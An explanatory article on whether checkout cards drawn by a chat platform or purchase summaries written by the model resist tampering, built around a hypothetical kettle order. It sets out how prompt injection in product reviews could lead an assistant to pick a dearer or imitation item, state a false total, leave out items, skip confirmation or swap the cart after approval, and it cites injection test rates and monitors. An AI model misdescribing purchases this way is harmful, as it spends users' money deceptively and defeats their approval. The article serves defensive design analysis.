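# Checkout cards drawn by the chat platform and purchase summaries written by the model: which is harder to falsify?

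## What does a chat assistant show you before you buy?

A chat assistant is a program that answers a user's typed messages with text from a large language model, which generates text by continuing the text it receives. The best-known is ChatGPT, from the US company OpenAI. OpenAI's assistants have been able to buy things since 2025. Because a purchase spends the user's money and can be tedious to undo, these products normally show the user the order before payment and ask them to approve or refuse it.

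The screen a user sees before buying should match the order, meaning what the user will actually receive and pay for. It usually does, but the two can differ if somebody has tampered with the assistant. How easily that happens depends on whether the words and figures on the screen come from the model or the platform. The model writes the text. The platform is the ordinary software around the model, which draws the chat window, stores card details and passes messages to merchants. Ordinary software follows its code, whereas a model's output depends on everything it has just read, including pages that strangers wrote.

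### How an assistant places an order

An invented purchase will serve as the example from here on. A user types: buy me one kettle, under $60 delivered.

The model cannot look up a price or pay for anything by itself. It writes tool calls, which are short structured messages that another program acts on. A developer first gives the model a list of available functions with a description of each. The model then writes a request, such as a product search for "kettle" with a maximum price. The platform passes the request on, and the result comes back to the model as text. The model may then make another call or reply to the user.

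Buying begins with a call that opens a checkout session, the merchant's record of an order in progress, with its items, delivery, tax and total. In the payment firm Checkout.com's instructions for merchants, *Accept a payment via ChatGPT*, the merchant's server returns the total, ChatGPT displays it, and the customer presses "Pay". ChatGPT then uses a tool named complete_checkout_session to send the merchant's server the order details and a payment token, a string that stands in for the card.

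Some assistants need no cooperation from the merchant. Operator, a 2025 OpenAI product, used screenshots to navigate ordinary web pages, clicking and typing as a person would. Clicking the order button replaced the final tool call.

In both designs, the user reads the model's sentences and the merchant receives its calls or clicks. Neither design forces the sentences to match the actions. A model can write that it has found a good kettle for $42 and, in the same turn, write a call that puts a different product in the basket.

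### How a web page can take over the assistant

Prompt injection is text that someone places in something a model reads, such as a product page, to get the model to follow the text's author instead of the user. It works because the user's request and the page both reach the model as text, and models do not reliably distinguish the user's instructions from instructions in the material they read. An injected model is one following such text at the moment of purchase.

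OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes prompt injection as a form of social engineering and compares it to phishing emails. In one of its examples, a user asks for help finding an apartment, and the assistant recommends a listing regardless of the user's stated preferences because an attacker has planted text in it. A kettle seller could do the same with a line in a product description or a customer review.

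In the hypothetical purchase, one request can lead to three different orders. Order A is what the user asked for. In the other two, a model compromised by prompt injection has chosen a more expensive listing (order B) or an imitation from another seller (order C). Tax is 9% of the kettle's price.

| Order | What the merchant will supply | Kettle | Delivery | Tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
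| A | The right kettle | $42.00 | $5.00 | $3.78 | $50.78 |
| B | A dearer listing | $79.00 | $5.00 | $7.11 | $91.11 |
| C | An imitation from another seller | $44.00 | $5.00 | $3.96 | $52.96 |

Order B is $31.11 over the limit, so a user who sees its true total has an obvious reason to refuse. Order C has the wrong seller and product, but it costs only $2.18 more than order A and is well under $60, so a user couldn't spot the problem from its figures.

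The user may have no sign that any of this has happened. The planted text can sit on a page that the user never opens, and the assistant's replies appear in the same window and the same tone as before. Even a request for permission can repeat the attacker's false account. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report released with that product, describes a test that OpenAI counted as a success. The user had asked Operator to check a Gmail inbox, where an email with a title beginning "Instructions for OpenAI Operator" directed the reader to take a survey. Operator stopped and asked before going further. But its question described the message as an email "from you" about a survey "that you requested me to complete". The user had made no such request in the conversation, but might well have said yes if in a hurry.

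OpenAI tested Operator on 31 prompt injection scenarios that had fooled earlier versions of the model. The model was susceptible in 62% of them with no protections, 47% with written instructions alone, and 23% in its final version. OpenAI reviewed the remaining cases and found one that truly concerned it, which a separate monitoring program had caught. Because OpenAI chose scenarios that had worked before, the figures measure progress against known attacks, not the odds that a shopper meets a successful one. They are also OpenAI's own figures, from January 2025, for a product it has since replaced.

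OpenAI has not claimed since then to have solved the problem. In November 2025 it wrote that it had not yet seen significant use of prompt injection by attackers, but expected them to put serious effort into it. A month later Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported OpenAI's view that some attacks on its Atlas browser will probably never go away. OpenAI compared the task to the fight against online scams, which never quite ends. It therefore seems reasonable to suppose that an injected model will occasionally reach the checkout, and to ask what the user will see when it does.

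### Four ways to show the order

In the first arrangement, the model describes the pending purchase in the chat and asks whether to go ahead. For order A, this model-written summary might be "One steel kettle, $50.78 with delivery and tax. Shall I order it?" Operator asked for confirmation this way.

A platform-drawn card is a checkout panel that the chat platform's software draws, with values that the model does not write. ChatGPT's Instant Checkout had one, which took its figures from the merchant's data. According to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), the user tapped "Buy" and confirmed the order, shipping and payment details without leaving the chat.

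In an app-drawn checkout, a merchant's app runs inside the chat and draws the panel itself. According to OpenAI's *Checkout API reference*, the app can show the totals and any cards the customer has already saved with that merchant. A private beta for selected marketplaces combines app-drawn and platform-drawn checkout. The app shows the basket, then ChatGPT opens its own payment sheet with the amount to charge.

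In a hand-over, the assistant stops and the user pays on the merchant's page. Operator called this takeover mode. It asked the user to take control when a site required a password or payment details, and it took no screenshots of what the user entered. The documentation for ChatGPT apps now recommends a similar approach to most developers, a link from ChatGPT to the merchant's own checkout.

One product can combine several of these. Operator asked for approval in its own words before submitting an order, and it also gave the user control of the browser to enter the card number.

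OpenAI has moved between the arrangements quickly. It released Operator to US Pro subscribers on January 23, 2025, and according to a later note in *Introducing Operator* (2025), the product became part of ChatGPT that July as ChatGPT agent. Instant Checkout followed on September 29, 2025, at first for single items from US sellers on Etsy. On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that merchants could use their own checkouts, since the first version had lacked the flexibility it wanted. TechInformed noted, however, that OpenAI's documentation still offered Instant Checkout to approved partners. On November 13, 2026, OpenAI introduced a payment service for ChatGPT's agents in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), again for US Pro subscribers first. According to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026),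 the user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card before each purchase and approves with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check. The card network issues a substitute card number for the payment only after the user approves.

### Three questions to ask of each

Either software or the model's own prose determines what a user sees before a purchase, in what order and under which labels. It may also determine whether the user sees anything at all, and a user who isn't shown an order can't refuse it. OpenAI trained Operator to ask before risky actions, and in OpenAI's test of 607 tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases that called for confirmation.

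A checkout card drawn by the platform can still show a false total, depending on where the platform gets the number. If the platform takes the total from the merchant's checkout session, order B appears as $91.11. If it uses a number that the model wrote into a tool call, a model compromised by prompt injection can write $50.78, and the card will make the false figure look official.

The distinction between a platform's card and a model's summary matters less when the model is merely mistaken. OpenAI ran Operator without protections on 100 everyday tasks and counted 13 errors, one of them a wrong item in a food delivery order. It estimates that its safeguards, chiefly confirmations, cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. That is plausible for unintended errors, because a model that has picked the wrong dish will often name that dish when it asks for approval, so the user can catch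 the mistake. A model under prompt injection, however, may be following instructions to name the dish the user requested while ordering a different one.

A payment is bound to what the user saw if it can be used only for the order that was on the screen. OpenAI promised something similar for Instant Checkout, whose payment tokens were valid only for specific amounts and merchants. A token for $50.78 at one shop could not be used to pay $91.11 or to buy an imitation from another seller. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a proposed common standard for purchases by AI agents, instead uses cryptographically signed records of the user's instructions to tie the request to the final transaction, as VentureBeat reported when Instant Checkout launched.

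A payment limit helps only if it comes from the same source as what the user sees. Suppose a prompt injection makes the model put order B in the checkout session while describing order A in the chat. The user agrees to $50.78, but the platform issues a token for the session's total, $91.11, and the payment goes through without exceeding any limit.

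## What can a prompt-injected model do to a summary it writes itself?

Operator is the best-documented case of a model-written summary, because outsiders have seen the instructions that told it when to ask.

### How Operator asked for approval

Those instructions were a system prompt, the text that a developer places ahead of every conversation. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, obtained a copy. The programmer Simon Willison then published extracts on his blog in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, including the rule on purchases. Operator had to ask the user for final confirmation before the last step of any task with side effects in the outside world, including submitting a purchase. It was told not to ask before intermediate steps, such as adding items to a cart.

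Asking the user only before placing an order is a sensible rule for a model that is working properly, because a cart is easy to empty and a question at every click would make the product slower than shopping by hand. But it leaves the user with a single question per purchase. A line planted in a search result could steer the model to the more expensive kettle (order B), and the model could add it to the cart without telling the user. The user would learn of this only when the model was about to place the order, and only in the model's words.

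The prompt also told Operator to ignore instructions on the screen, and to check with the user before following any that came from emails or websites. The model processes these rules as text, alongside whatever the attacker has written. In OpenAI's tests, written instructions alone had helped only somewhat.

The model could also choose its own wording. OpenAI's Operator system card shows two sample confirmations. In one, the model reports that it has drafted an email asking for a password reset and offers to send it. In the other, it has selected a group of emails and asks whether to delete them. Both are short, friendly and clear, but neither has fixed fields, so a purchase confirmation in this style would have no guaranteed place for the total, the seller or the list of items.

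Users could watch the browser Operator worked in, so a careful shopper could compare the question with the merchant's page. Users also saw that page if they had to take over the browser to enter card details, but a shop that already had their card might not require this. OpenAI's description of Operator does not mention any software that made the comparison for the user.

### Four false accounts of a kettle

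Suppose that a planted product review has taken over the model during the kettle purchase.

The crudest falsehood a prompt-injected model can write is a false total. Suppose the cart holds order B, for which the merchant will charge $91.11, and the model writes, "One steel kettle, $50.78 with delivery and tax. Shall I order it?" The model doesn't need to invent the lower price, since it may have seen it in order A's listing in the same search. The user says yes and discovers the extra $40.33 on the receipt or card statement.

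A prompt-injected model can mislead the user by leaving an item out of the summary, without stating a false number. Suppose it puts the right kettle in the cart and adds an $8 cleaning kit that the attacker sells. The total rises to $59.50 with tax, which is still within the user's limit. If the summary is "One steel kettle, $59.50 with delivery and tax," the charge is correct, and a user who hasn't worked out what the kettle should cost has no reason to object.

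To disguise order C, the imitation, the model can give the true total of $52.96, describe the kettle that the user wanted, and name the wrong seller or none. The total will match the card statement, so this user may notice only when the parcel arrives or the kettle fails.

Finally, the model can place an order without asking the user to confirm. Operator's pause before payment depended on the model's behaviour, as did the wording of the summary. If planted text persuades the model that the user has already agreed, the model can press the order button and report afterwards that it has bought the kettle.

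In a variation on these attacks, the model puts order A in the cart, describes it accurately and gets a "yes" from the user, then swaps in order B before pressing the button. A "yes" typed into a chat is not bound to a particular cart, so the approval itself would not stop the second order.

The attacker doesn't have to know any of these figures in advance. They can use the planted text to instruct the model to describe the purchase in the terms the user asked for, and the model will supply a plausible price and description from the conversation, using the same skill that makes it a useful shopping assistant.

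### The argument in symbols

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) states the weakness formally. It covers browsers that a model operates, as in Operator, and an attack called Lies-in-the-Loop, which targets the approval step. The attacker pads the approval request with harmless text, pushes the dangerous part out of view, or gets the model to write a misleading summary.

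Let a be the action awaiting approval, and let θ(a) be its true parameters: what kind of action it is, which site it goes to, who receives the money and how much. Let I be the instruction that the user typed, and σ the description that the user sees. In current products, Irshad and colleagues argue,

σ = f(ℓ, m)

where ℓ is a label from the web page, such as the words on a button, and m is text that the model wrote. The user approves if σ appears consistent with I.

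For order B, I is "buy me one kettle, under $60 delivered", θ(a) is a payment of $91.11 for the more expensive listing, and m is the sentence about a $50.78 kettle. The sentence matches the request, so the user approves. The attacker succeeds whenever θ(a) is harmful and σ looks harmless. The formula allows this because θ(a) does not appear on the right-hand side. An honest model's summary will normally match the order, but only because the model read the page and reported it correctly.

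A button's label can mislead even when nobody has taken over the model. In one of the paper's examples, a button marked "Save draft" makes a money transfer, so a confirmation that repeats the label asks the user to approve saving a draft. Page authors can also write labels that most people never see, such as the aria-label attribute, which describes a button to screen-reading software and which many browser agents also read. A dishonest shop could label its order button "Continue", and a model told to ask only before the last step might not realise it had reached it.

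A trustworthy confirmation would instead have the form

σ = g(θ(a), I)

Here software derives the description from the action's true parameters and the user's instruction, and shows it somewhere the attacker can't alter. Where the description appears matters as much as how it is computed, because a web page's author could hide or restyle a correct description shown inside the page. Irshad and colleagues, who have also built and tested their design, draw the description in the browser's own frame, outside the page. At submission, their software checks that the recipient and the amount are still the ones the user approved, which guards against the swapped cart.

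The formula includes the user's instruction so that the software can flag anything the user never asked for. In the paper's version, a recipient or amount that the user did not mention triggers a warning. Taken literally, this rule is too broad for shopping. The user typed "$60", so the correct total of $50.78 would trigger a warning just as $91.11 would. The paper's list of parameters also omits the product. A version for shopping would have to include the items and the seller in θ(a), or order C could get through with an accurate description of its price.

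The premise that the attacker can influence m is contestable. Irshad and colleagues treat the model as potentially compromised and don't assume that what it writes is honest. Security researchers commonly plan for the worst case like this, but doing so doesn't establish how often the worst case happens.

### What you see is what you sign

The idea behind this remedy is much older than chat assistants. According to Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?*, the security company's founder, Peter Landrock, and its chief technology officer, Torben Pedersen, coined the phrase "what you see is what you sign" in 1998.

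The principle was meant for digital signatures. A digital signature is a code that a computer calculates from a document and a secret key, so that others can check who signed the document and whether anyone has changed it since. The person reads a screen, but the computer signs a file. If the computer displays a contract for $500 and signs one for $5,000, the signature on the second contract is still mathematically valid. The principle requires that the signer sees the authentic document and can sign only if nobody has tampered with it.

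The display is part of the security system. Josang and Alfayyadh (2008), in *Robust WYSIWYS*, argued that a digital signature depends on the integrity of the machine as well as the strength of the mathematics. They considered general-purpose computers untrustworthy in principle for signing, because it is extremely hard to establish that such a machine is sound. They also noted that people can have strong financial incentives to manipulate it. Their method worked directly only for plain text documents.

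Taken strictly, the slogan "what you see is what you sign" is wrong. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues point out in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* that signers never see the bits they sign, only one possible representation of them. Shoppers are in the same position, because the checkout session is a record on a merchant's server and every screen is a rendering of it. It therefore matters how predictable the rendering is. Ordinary display software should show the same record the same way each time, whereas a model writes a new paraphrase that can be affected by anything else it has read, including the attacker's text.

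Irshad and colleagues place their card in this tradition, along with hardware wallets, which are small devices that hold the keys to a person's cryptocurrency. The wallets show each payment on their own trusted display, so a compromised computer can't misrepresent it. Irshad and colleagues also credit Weng, who applied the principle to agents that write and run code and called it "consent integrity".

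When a shopper types "yes" to an assistant, the reply authorises whatever the model does next. It does the same job as a digital signature, although it isn't one.

### How often do models ask, and how often do attacks work?

OpenAI measured how often Operator asked for confirmation separately from its susceptibility to prompt injection. OpenAI (2025) reported both results for the model that replaced Operator's first one in May 2025, in an addendum to a later system card. The new model asked for confirmation in 94% of the cases that called for it, up from 92%, and in every financial transaction in the test set. Its susceptibility to the earlier injection scenarios was 20%, down from 23%.

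Asking before every financial transaction is a good result, and it suggests that a model working normally will rarely buy something without asking. But the result only counts questions, and OpenAI does not report scoring whether they were accurate. A model that asks "Shall I order the $50.78 kettle?" with a $91.11 kettle in the cart would still count as having asked. OpenAI also does not mention planted text in these tasks. The injection test covers attacks, but OpenAI does not break down the successful ones by what the model then told the user. Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, expanded on the same controls, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*.

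Newer models resist injection better. Anthropic reported that the largest safety gains of its Claude Opus 5 agents were in resisting injection, including when they used a browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the figures from Anthropic's system card, and VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6, which came out earlier in the year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the result for GPT-6 Astra.

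| Date | Agent | Test | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator, first model | 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions | 23% |
| May 2025 | Operator, second model | The same scenarios | 20% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface | One attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface | Up to 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
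| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, using a browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks through third-party content | 0.21% |

The tests differ too much for the table to be a ranking, and none is specifically about shopping. The table does show that an attack's success depends heavily on how many times the attacker tries. About one in six attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded on the first attempt, but without safeguards the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. An attacker who can plant many versions of a product review is closer to having 200 attempts than one.

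The 0% for Opus 5 is impressive, but 129 scenarios are too few to rule out a small failure rate. If the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true failure rate of about 2% would still produce no failures in 129 tries roughly one time in thirteen. In a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks worked 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

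OpenAI's 0.21% figure for Astra is 100% minus its reported defence success rate, which rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. That cut failures to about one-eighteenth of their earlier level. OpenAI has also retired two older injection tests because recent models do almost perfectly on them, and it found Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised transactions in realistic browsing and workplace tests. These results are strong, but they are for attacks that OpenAI generated itself, and a small failure rate can matter in a popular product. If the same 0.21% applied to a million purchases in which the assistant read planted text, about 2,100 of them would go to the attacker.

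None of these numbers isolates the case that matters most at checkout, where the model obeys the attacker and then hides it from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which an attack generally succeeded only if the model's reply didn't reveal it. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan has continued to run the competition on newer models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes rounds up to August 2026, with scenarios that include unintended financial transactions.

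### Do training and monitoring solve the problem?

A defender of model-written summaries can point to this progress. If an attack works a fraction of a percent of the time, and a second program catches most of the attacks that succeed, false summaries may become so rare that the occasional refund costs less than building checkout cards with every merchant. A summary in the chat also works on any site the model can use, and it can mention things a standard card might leave out, such as a late delivery date.

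Companies continue to invest in both defences. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reports that OpenAI updated its Atlas browser with a model trained against attacks. Monitors can also be effective. The one that supervised Operator caught 76 of 77 injection attempts and raised a false alarm on 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, about one in 300. When testers found new attacks, OpenAI raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day. In Anthropic's tests, an attacker had 100 attempts at each browser environment. Claude Opus 4.5 alone failed against 8.0% of the attacks, and Anthropic's improved safeguards reduced that to 1.4%.

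Better defences of this kind make false summaries rarer, but a summary written by the model still doesn't provide a second check on the model, which is the reason for asking the user at all. Suppose an attack takes over the model in 2% of attempts, and an accurate, independent display leads users to refuse nine in ten bad orders. Then only 0.2% of attacks end in a purchase. If the injected model writes the display, it can describe the purchase those users wanted, and the figure could remain near 2%. OpenAI called Operator's confirmations and similar measures "speed bumps for potential attackers", which seems about right.

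The summary will probably still stop some attacks. The attacker has to hide the changed order as well as make it, and an attack may get the more expensive kettle into the cart without changing how the model describes it. The user then sees $91.11 in the summary and refuses. But attackers can test their wording on the same public product beforehand, and they have good reason to keep the versions that produce a reassuring summary.

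Many assistants keep a log of their tool calls, which might contain the details of the true order, so a user could check the summary against it. Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively, and a shopper buying a $42 kettle is unlikely to try.

A monitor is arguably more independent because it is a separate program. Google uses one in case the model fails to ask the user for confirmation. *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* describes an "Action Safety Agent" that evaluates each proposed action and is designed to require explicit confirmation before high-impact ones. The model that has been reading strangers' web pages therefore no longer decides alone whether to ask, but this doesn't determine who writes the question. Google also acknowledges that no detector catches every injection attempt, and it adds fixed rules outside the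 model for outgoing links.

Irshad and colleagues see the two kinds of defence as complementary. Training and monitoring reduce how often a model attempts a harmful action, and a faithful confirmation gives the user an accurate account of any action the model still attempts.

The Operator monitor looked for suspicious text on the screen, and a monitor of that type can miss a false total if the planted line resembles an ordinary product description. A monitor would need the true total to catch the false one directly. Where the merchant supplies a checkout session, the platform already has the true total and could show it to the user. On an ordinary website, where the assistant has only the page, a second program could read the total from the page and compare it with the model's sentence. This would expose order B if the shop is honest and the attacker has planted only a review, provided that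 the review doesn't take over the second program as well.

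## Where do the figures on ChatGPT's Instant Checkout card come from?

Instant Checkout read the total from the merchant's checkout session. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open standard that OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published when the feature launched, defines how ChatGPT and the merchant exchange that record.

The business remains the seller. It sets the price, works out the tax, charges the card and handles refunds. The business's name also appears on the customer's card statement, according to OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production*.

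In the protocol's documents, OpenAI uses "ChatGPT" to mean the model and the surrounding software together. Stripe uses "agent" just as broadly, for something that can hold a Stripe account and issue payment tokens. So a statement that ChatGPT creates a checkout session doesn't establish whether the model wrote the request. The list of fields is better evidence because it limits what a request can contain, whether the model or the software wrote it.

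### Order A, step by step

Before anyone shops, the merchant gives OpenAI a product feed, a file with each product's identifier, description, price, stock and pictures. Merchants send a new copy daily, according to OpenAI's *Key concepts*, and ChatGPT uses it to show products in search. The user asks for one kettle for under $60 including delivery, looks at a $42.00 kettle and taps "Buy".

ChatGPT then asks the merchant's server to create a checkout session. OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* requires this request to contain a list of items, each consisting of only an identifier and a quantity, such as "kettle_a" and 1 for order A. The request may also include the buyer's contact details and a delivery address, but neither it nor the later requests that update and complete the session have a field for a price, a tax or a total. Even an injected model that wrote all of these requests itself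 would have nowhere to enter a false price.

The merchant's server looks up the item and replies with what OpenAI calls an "authoritative cart state", the merchant's own current version of the order. Once the merchant has an address, the reply includes tax and delivery options. In OpenAI's example, the cheapest option starts out selected. For order A, the main fields would be roughly these:

```
status               ready_for_payment
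currency             usd
line_items           item: kettle_a    quantity: 1
                     base_amount 4200  discount 0  tax 378  total 4578
fulfillment_options  Standard          500   (selected)
totals               Item total       4200
                     Tax               378
                     Delivery          500
                     Total            5078
messages             (none)
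```

The amounts are in cents, so 5078 is $50.78. The field names are OpenAI's, while the values and the simplified layout belong to the example. OpenAI also specifies how the total should add up:

total = item prices − item discounts − other discounts + delivery + tax + fees

For order A, that is 4200 − 0 − 0 + 500 + 378 + 0 = 5078. The merchant supplies each total along with a label to show the customer.

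ChatGPT draws the card from the merchant's reply, which must include the whole checkout state every time. According to the Agentic Commerce Protocol's website, this lets assistants draw their screens "without guessing".

If the user picks another delivery option, ChatGPT sends the merchant that option's identifier, and the merchant recalculates the total and returns the full session. In OpenAI's example, switching from standard to express delivery raises the delivery charge from $1.00 to $5.00 and the total from $4.30 to $8.30. Before launch, merchants must show that their totals update correctly when the delivery option changes. A shop that sends an order in several parcels must combine the charges so the user sees a single total.

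The user checks the checkout card and presses "Pay". OpenAI sends the payment card details to the merchant's payment processor with a set of limits, and the processor returns a payment token. ChatGPT passes this token to the merchant in a request to complete the session. The merchant runs its usual fraud checks and accepts or declines the order. If it accepts, it charges the payment card and returns the completed session with an order number and a link where the user can look up the order.

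In Checkout.com's instructions, *Accept a payment via ChatGPT*, ChatGPT likewise requests the token only after the customer presses "Pay".

### Who sets each field?

The table below lists what a user needs to check a purchase. "No" means that OpenAI and Stripe document no way for the model to do it, which is weaker evidence than a test in which someone tried and failed.

| Field | Who sets it | Can the model influence it? | Can the model change how the card shows it? |
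|---|---|---|---|
| Item identifier and quantity | ChatGPT, in its request to the merchant | Probably, through the listing it offers and the number | No |
| Product name and picture | Probably the merchant, in the product feed | By offering another listing | Unclear |
| Seller's name | Probably OpenAI's record of the merchant | By offering another seller's listing | Unclear |
| Item price and discount | Merchant | By changing the listing or quantity | No |
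| Delivery address | User, through ChatGPT | Unclear | No |
| Delivery options and charges | Merchant | By changing the listing, quantity or perhaps address | No |
| Selected delivery option | Merchant at first, then the user | Unclear | No |
| Tax | Merchant | By changing the listing, quantity or perhaps address | No |
| Total | Merchant | By changing any of the above | No |
| Labels beside the totals | Merchant | By offering another merchant's listing | No |
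| Messages, such as a safety warning | Merchant | By changing the listing or perhaps address | No |

The model can change the total on the card only by getting a different order into the session, and the card then shows what that order costs. In the notation of Irshad and colleagues, the card's figures come from θ(a), the true parameters of the purchase.

It is less clear where the product's name comes from. A line item in the session has no title or picture, and the session has no field for the seller's name. Presumably ChatGPT's software uses the item's identifier to find the title and picture in the merchant's feed, since the feed exists to help ChatGPT display products and there is no obvious reason to have a model retype their names. But OpenAI's specification of the session doesn't confirm this. If the model could write the title, an imitation kettle could appear under the genuine kettle's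 name, next to a correct price.

OpenAI writes that ChatGPT collects the delivery address from the user, which could mean a form or a sentence typed into the chat. If the model fills in the address from the conversation, a prompt injection might make it send the order to somebody else. But the merchant's reply repeats the address, and Instant Checkout asked users to confirm their shipping details, so the user would at least have a chance to notice a wrong address.

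### Orders B and C on the card

Suppose a planted review leads the model to offer order B, the more expensive listing. In the chat, the model writes that the kettle costs $50.78 with delivery and tax. The user taps "Buy", and ChatGPT sends the merchant the identifier for the $79.00 kettle. The merchant's server returns 7900 + 500 + 711 = 9111, so the card shows $91.11. The false price may still be visible earlier in the chat, but the model has no documented way to put it on the card.

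The model might instead raise the quantity. Two of the $42.00 kettles would come to $96.56 if delivery stayed at $5.00, and the card would show that total. At launch, Instant Checkout supported only single-item purchases, which probably limited this kind of manipulation further. The protocol has since expanded, and Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* lists catalogue browsing and shopping carts among its functions.

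For order C, the imitation from another seller, the merchant's server returns a total of 5296 cents (4400 + 500 + 396). The card shows $52.96 and, if the title comes from the feed, the product name the seller chose. Everything on the card is accurate and the total is $7.04 below the user's limit, so the user has to notice that this is the wrong kettle.

The card can't show whether the order matches what the user asked for, because the session has no field for the request. ChatGPT could compare the two, as Irshad and colleagues recommend, since it has both the conversation and the session, but the protocol doesn't require it to. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026), which proposes design principles for online fashion shops, points out that the protocol doesn't specify what a person needs to see in order to approve an agent's action. The protocol also doesn't ensure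 that the product shown matches the product delivered, so a merchant can misdescribe its own goods here as on any website.

OpenAI has reduced the risk from dishonest sellers by limiting Instant Checkout to approved partners. This should keep out newly created fake shops. It is probably less effective on a marketplace such as Etsy, where OpenAI approves the marketplace rather than each of its thousands of small sellers.

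### What the payment token limits

In the cases so far, the order changed before the user saw the card. It could also change between the tap on "Pay" and the charge, which the limits on the payment token are meant to prevent.

OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* lists the limits, together called an allowance. The token for order A would work once, for up to US$50.78, at one merchant and in one checkout session, until a stated time. OpenAI sets the maximum and the expiry from what the user selected on the screen. The figure on the card and the payment limit therefore come from the same session, unlike in the earlier example, where the model described order A while the platform issued a token for order B.

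OpenAI's payment processors appear to work similarly. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* has the application set the maximum to match the transaction's total and lets it cancel the token at any time before the seller uses it. In the sample request in Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken*, the caller identifies itself with a secret key and sets the currency, maximum and expiry. A platform has no reason to show that key to its model. Lago, a billing software company that accepts these tokens, tells its customers that Stripe rejects a payment if the token has expired or hit its limit. PayPal describes a one-time token for its Braintree service that works for only one merchant ID. It tells merchants that they can configure the amount and time restrictions, which is a little odd because the limit is partly meant to restrain merchants.

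With these limits in place, suppose that the user approves order A and something then alters the purchase:

- If order B replaces order A, the merchant needs $91.11 and the token allows $50.78. The processor should refuse the payment.
- If order C replaces order A, the price is $2.18 too high. The seller is also wrong, provided that the token names the individual seller.
- If the merchant tries to charge twice, or days later, the single-use rule or the expiry should prevent it. OpenAI specifies the format of the expiry time but no maximum, so how late is too late depends on what OpenAI chooses.
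- If the same shop substitutes a $38.00 kettle in the same session, the total is $46.42 and the payment can go through.

The last case works because the allowance has no field for the items. It has no field for the delivery address either, so a parcel could go to a different house without breaking any limit, as long as the total didn't rise. The session identifier offers limited protection because the contents of a session can change while its identifier stays the same. According to the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Checkout* page, an update that includes items replaces the entire list.

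Google's Agent Payments Protocol also ties the payment to the contents of the checkout. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) explains in its security analysis of the protocol that the merchant signs the checkout, and software computes a hash of the signed file, a short code that will almost certainly be different if anything in the file changes. The records of what the user agreed to buy and what the user agreed to pay both include this hash, so the check fails if somebody tries to use the payment record for another checkout. A $38.00 kettle could not replace the $42.00 one, even though it costs less.

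This gap in OpenAI's token is probably small in practice. An outsider can't send the merchant an update, because merchants must authenticate every request and verify its signature. The merchant could alter its own record, but it could also cheat by shipping the wrong kettle, regardless of the token. The remaining risk is that an injected model changes the session after the user has pressed "Pay", if ChatGPT allows it. The documents don't suggest that it does, but they also don't require the session to be locked at that point. ChatGPT could protect against a late change by fetching the session again before it completes the purchase, and the protocol includes a request for this.

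The gap matters more on a marketplace. If the attacker and the honest kettle seller both sell through the same site, and the merchant named in the token is that site, a cheaper imitation from the attacker could meet every limit. Stripe offers an optional identifier that can tie a token to a specific seller or cart, which would fix this where applications use it.

A hash would not stop order C if the model proposed that order before the user approved anything. The merchant would sign an accurate record of the imitation kettle, the user would agree to it, and all the codes would match. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* cites tests of Google's protocol by Debi and colleagues in which prompt injection manipulated the model's choices before the signature, while the cryptography still worked correctly.

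### What OpenAI and Stripe leave open

The largest open question is how the model's output determines which listing appears. OpenAI wrote at launch that ChatGPT ranked products purely by relevance to the user and that sellers couldn't pay for placement. When several merchants sell the same product, ChatGPT considers availability, price, quality, whether a merchant is the primary seller and whether it offers Instant Checkout. OpenAI did not explain how much of this selection the model does.

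Perhaps ordinary search software ranks the products and the model only writes the text around them. It would then be hard to move order B to the top with a planted review. Or the model might read the search results and pick the products to show, in which case the review could influence its choice directly. In Checkout.com's version, ChatGPT calls one tool on the merchant's server to get the products and another to create the session. Models normally write tool calls, so the model may well write the item's identifier in this version. The merchant prices the item in all of these designs, so the way products are chosen affects how often order B reaches the card, but not what the card shows when it does.

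A merchant also can't see whether the user tapped anything. The signature on a request shows that it came from OpenAI, but the request to complete a session contains a payment token and perhaps some details about the buyer, with no signature or other evidence from the user. OpenAI promised that users "explicitly confirm each step before any action is taken", and there is no particular reason to doubt that its software enforced this. But the merchant has to take OpenAI's word for it, and in a sense the user does too, because confirmation depends on how OpenAI built ChatGPT and the protocol doesn't guarantee it.

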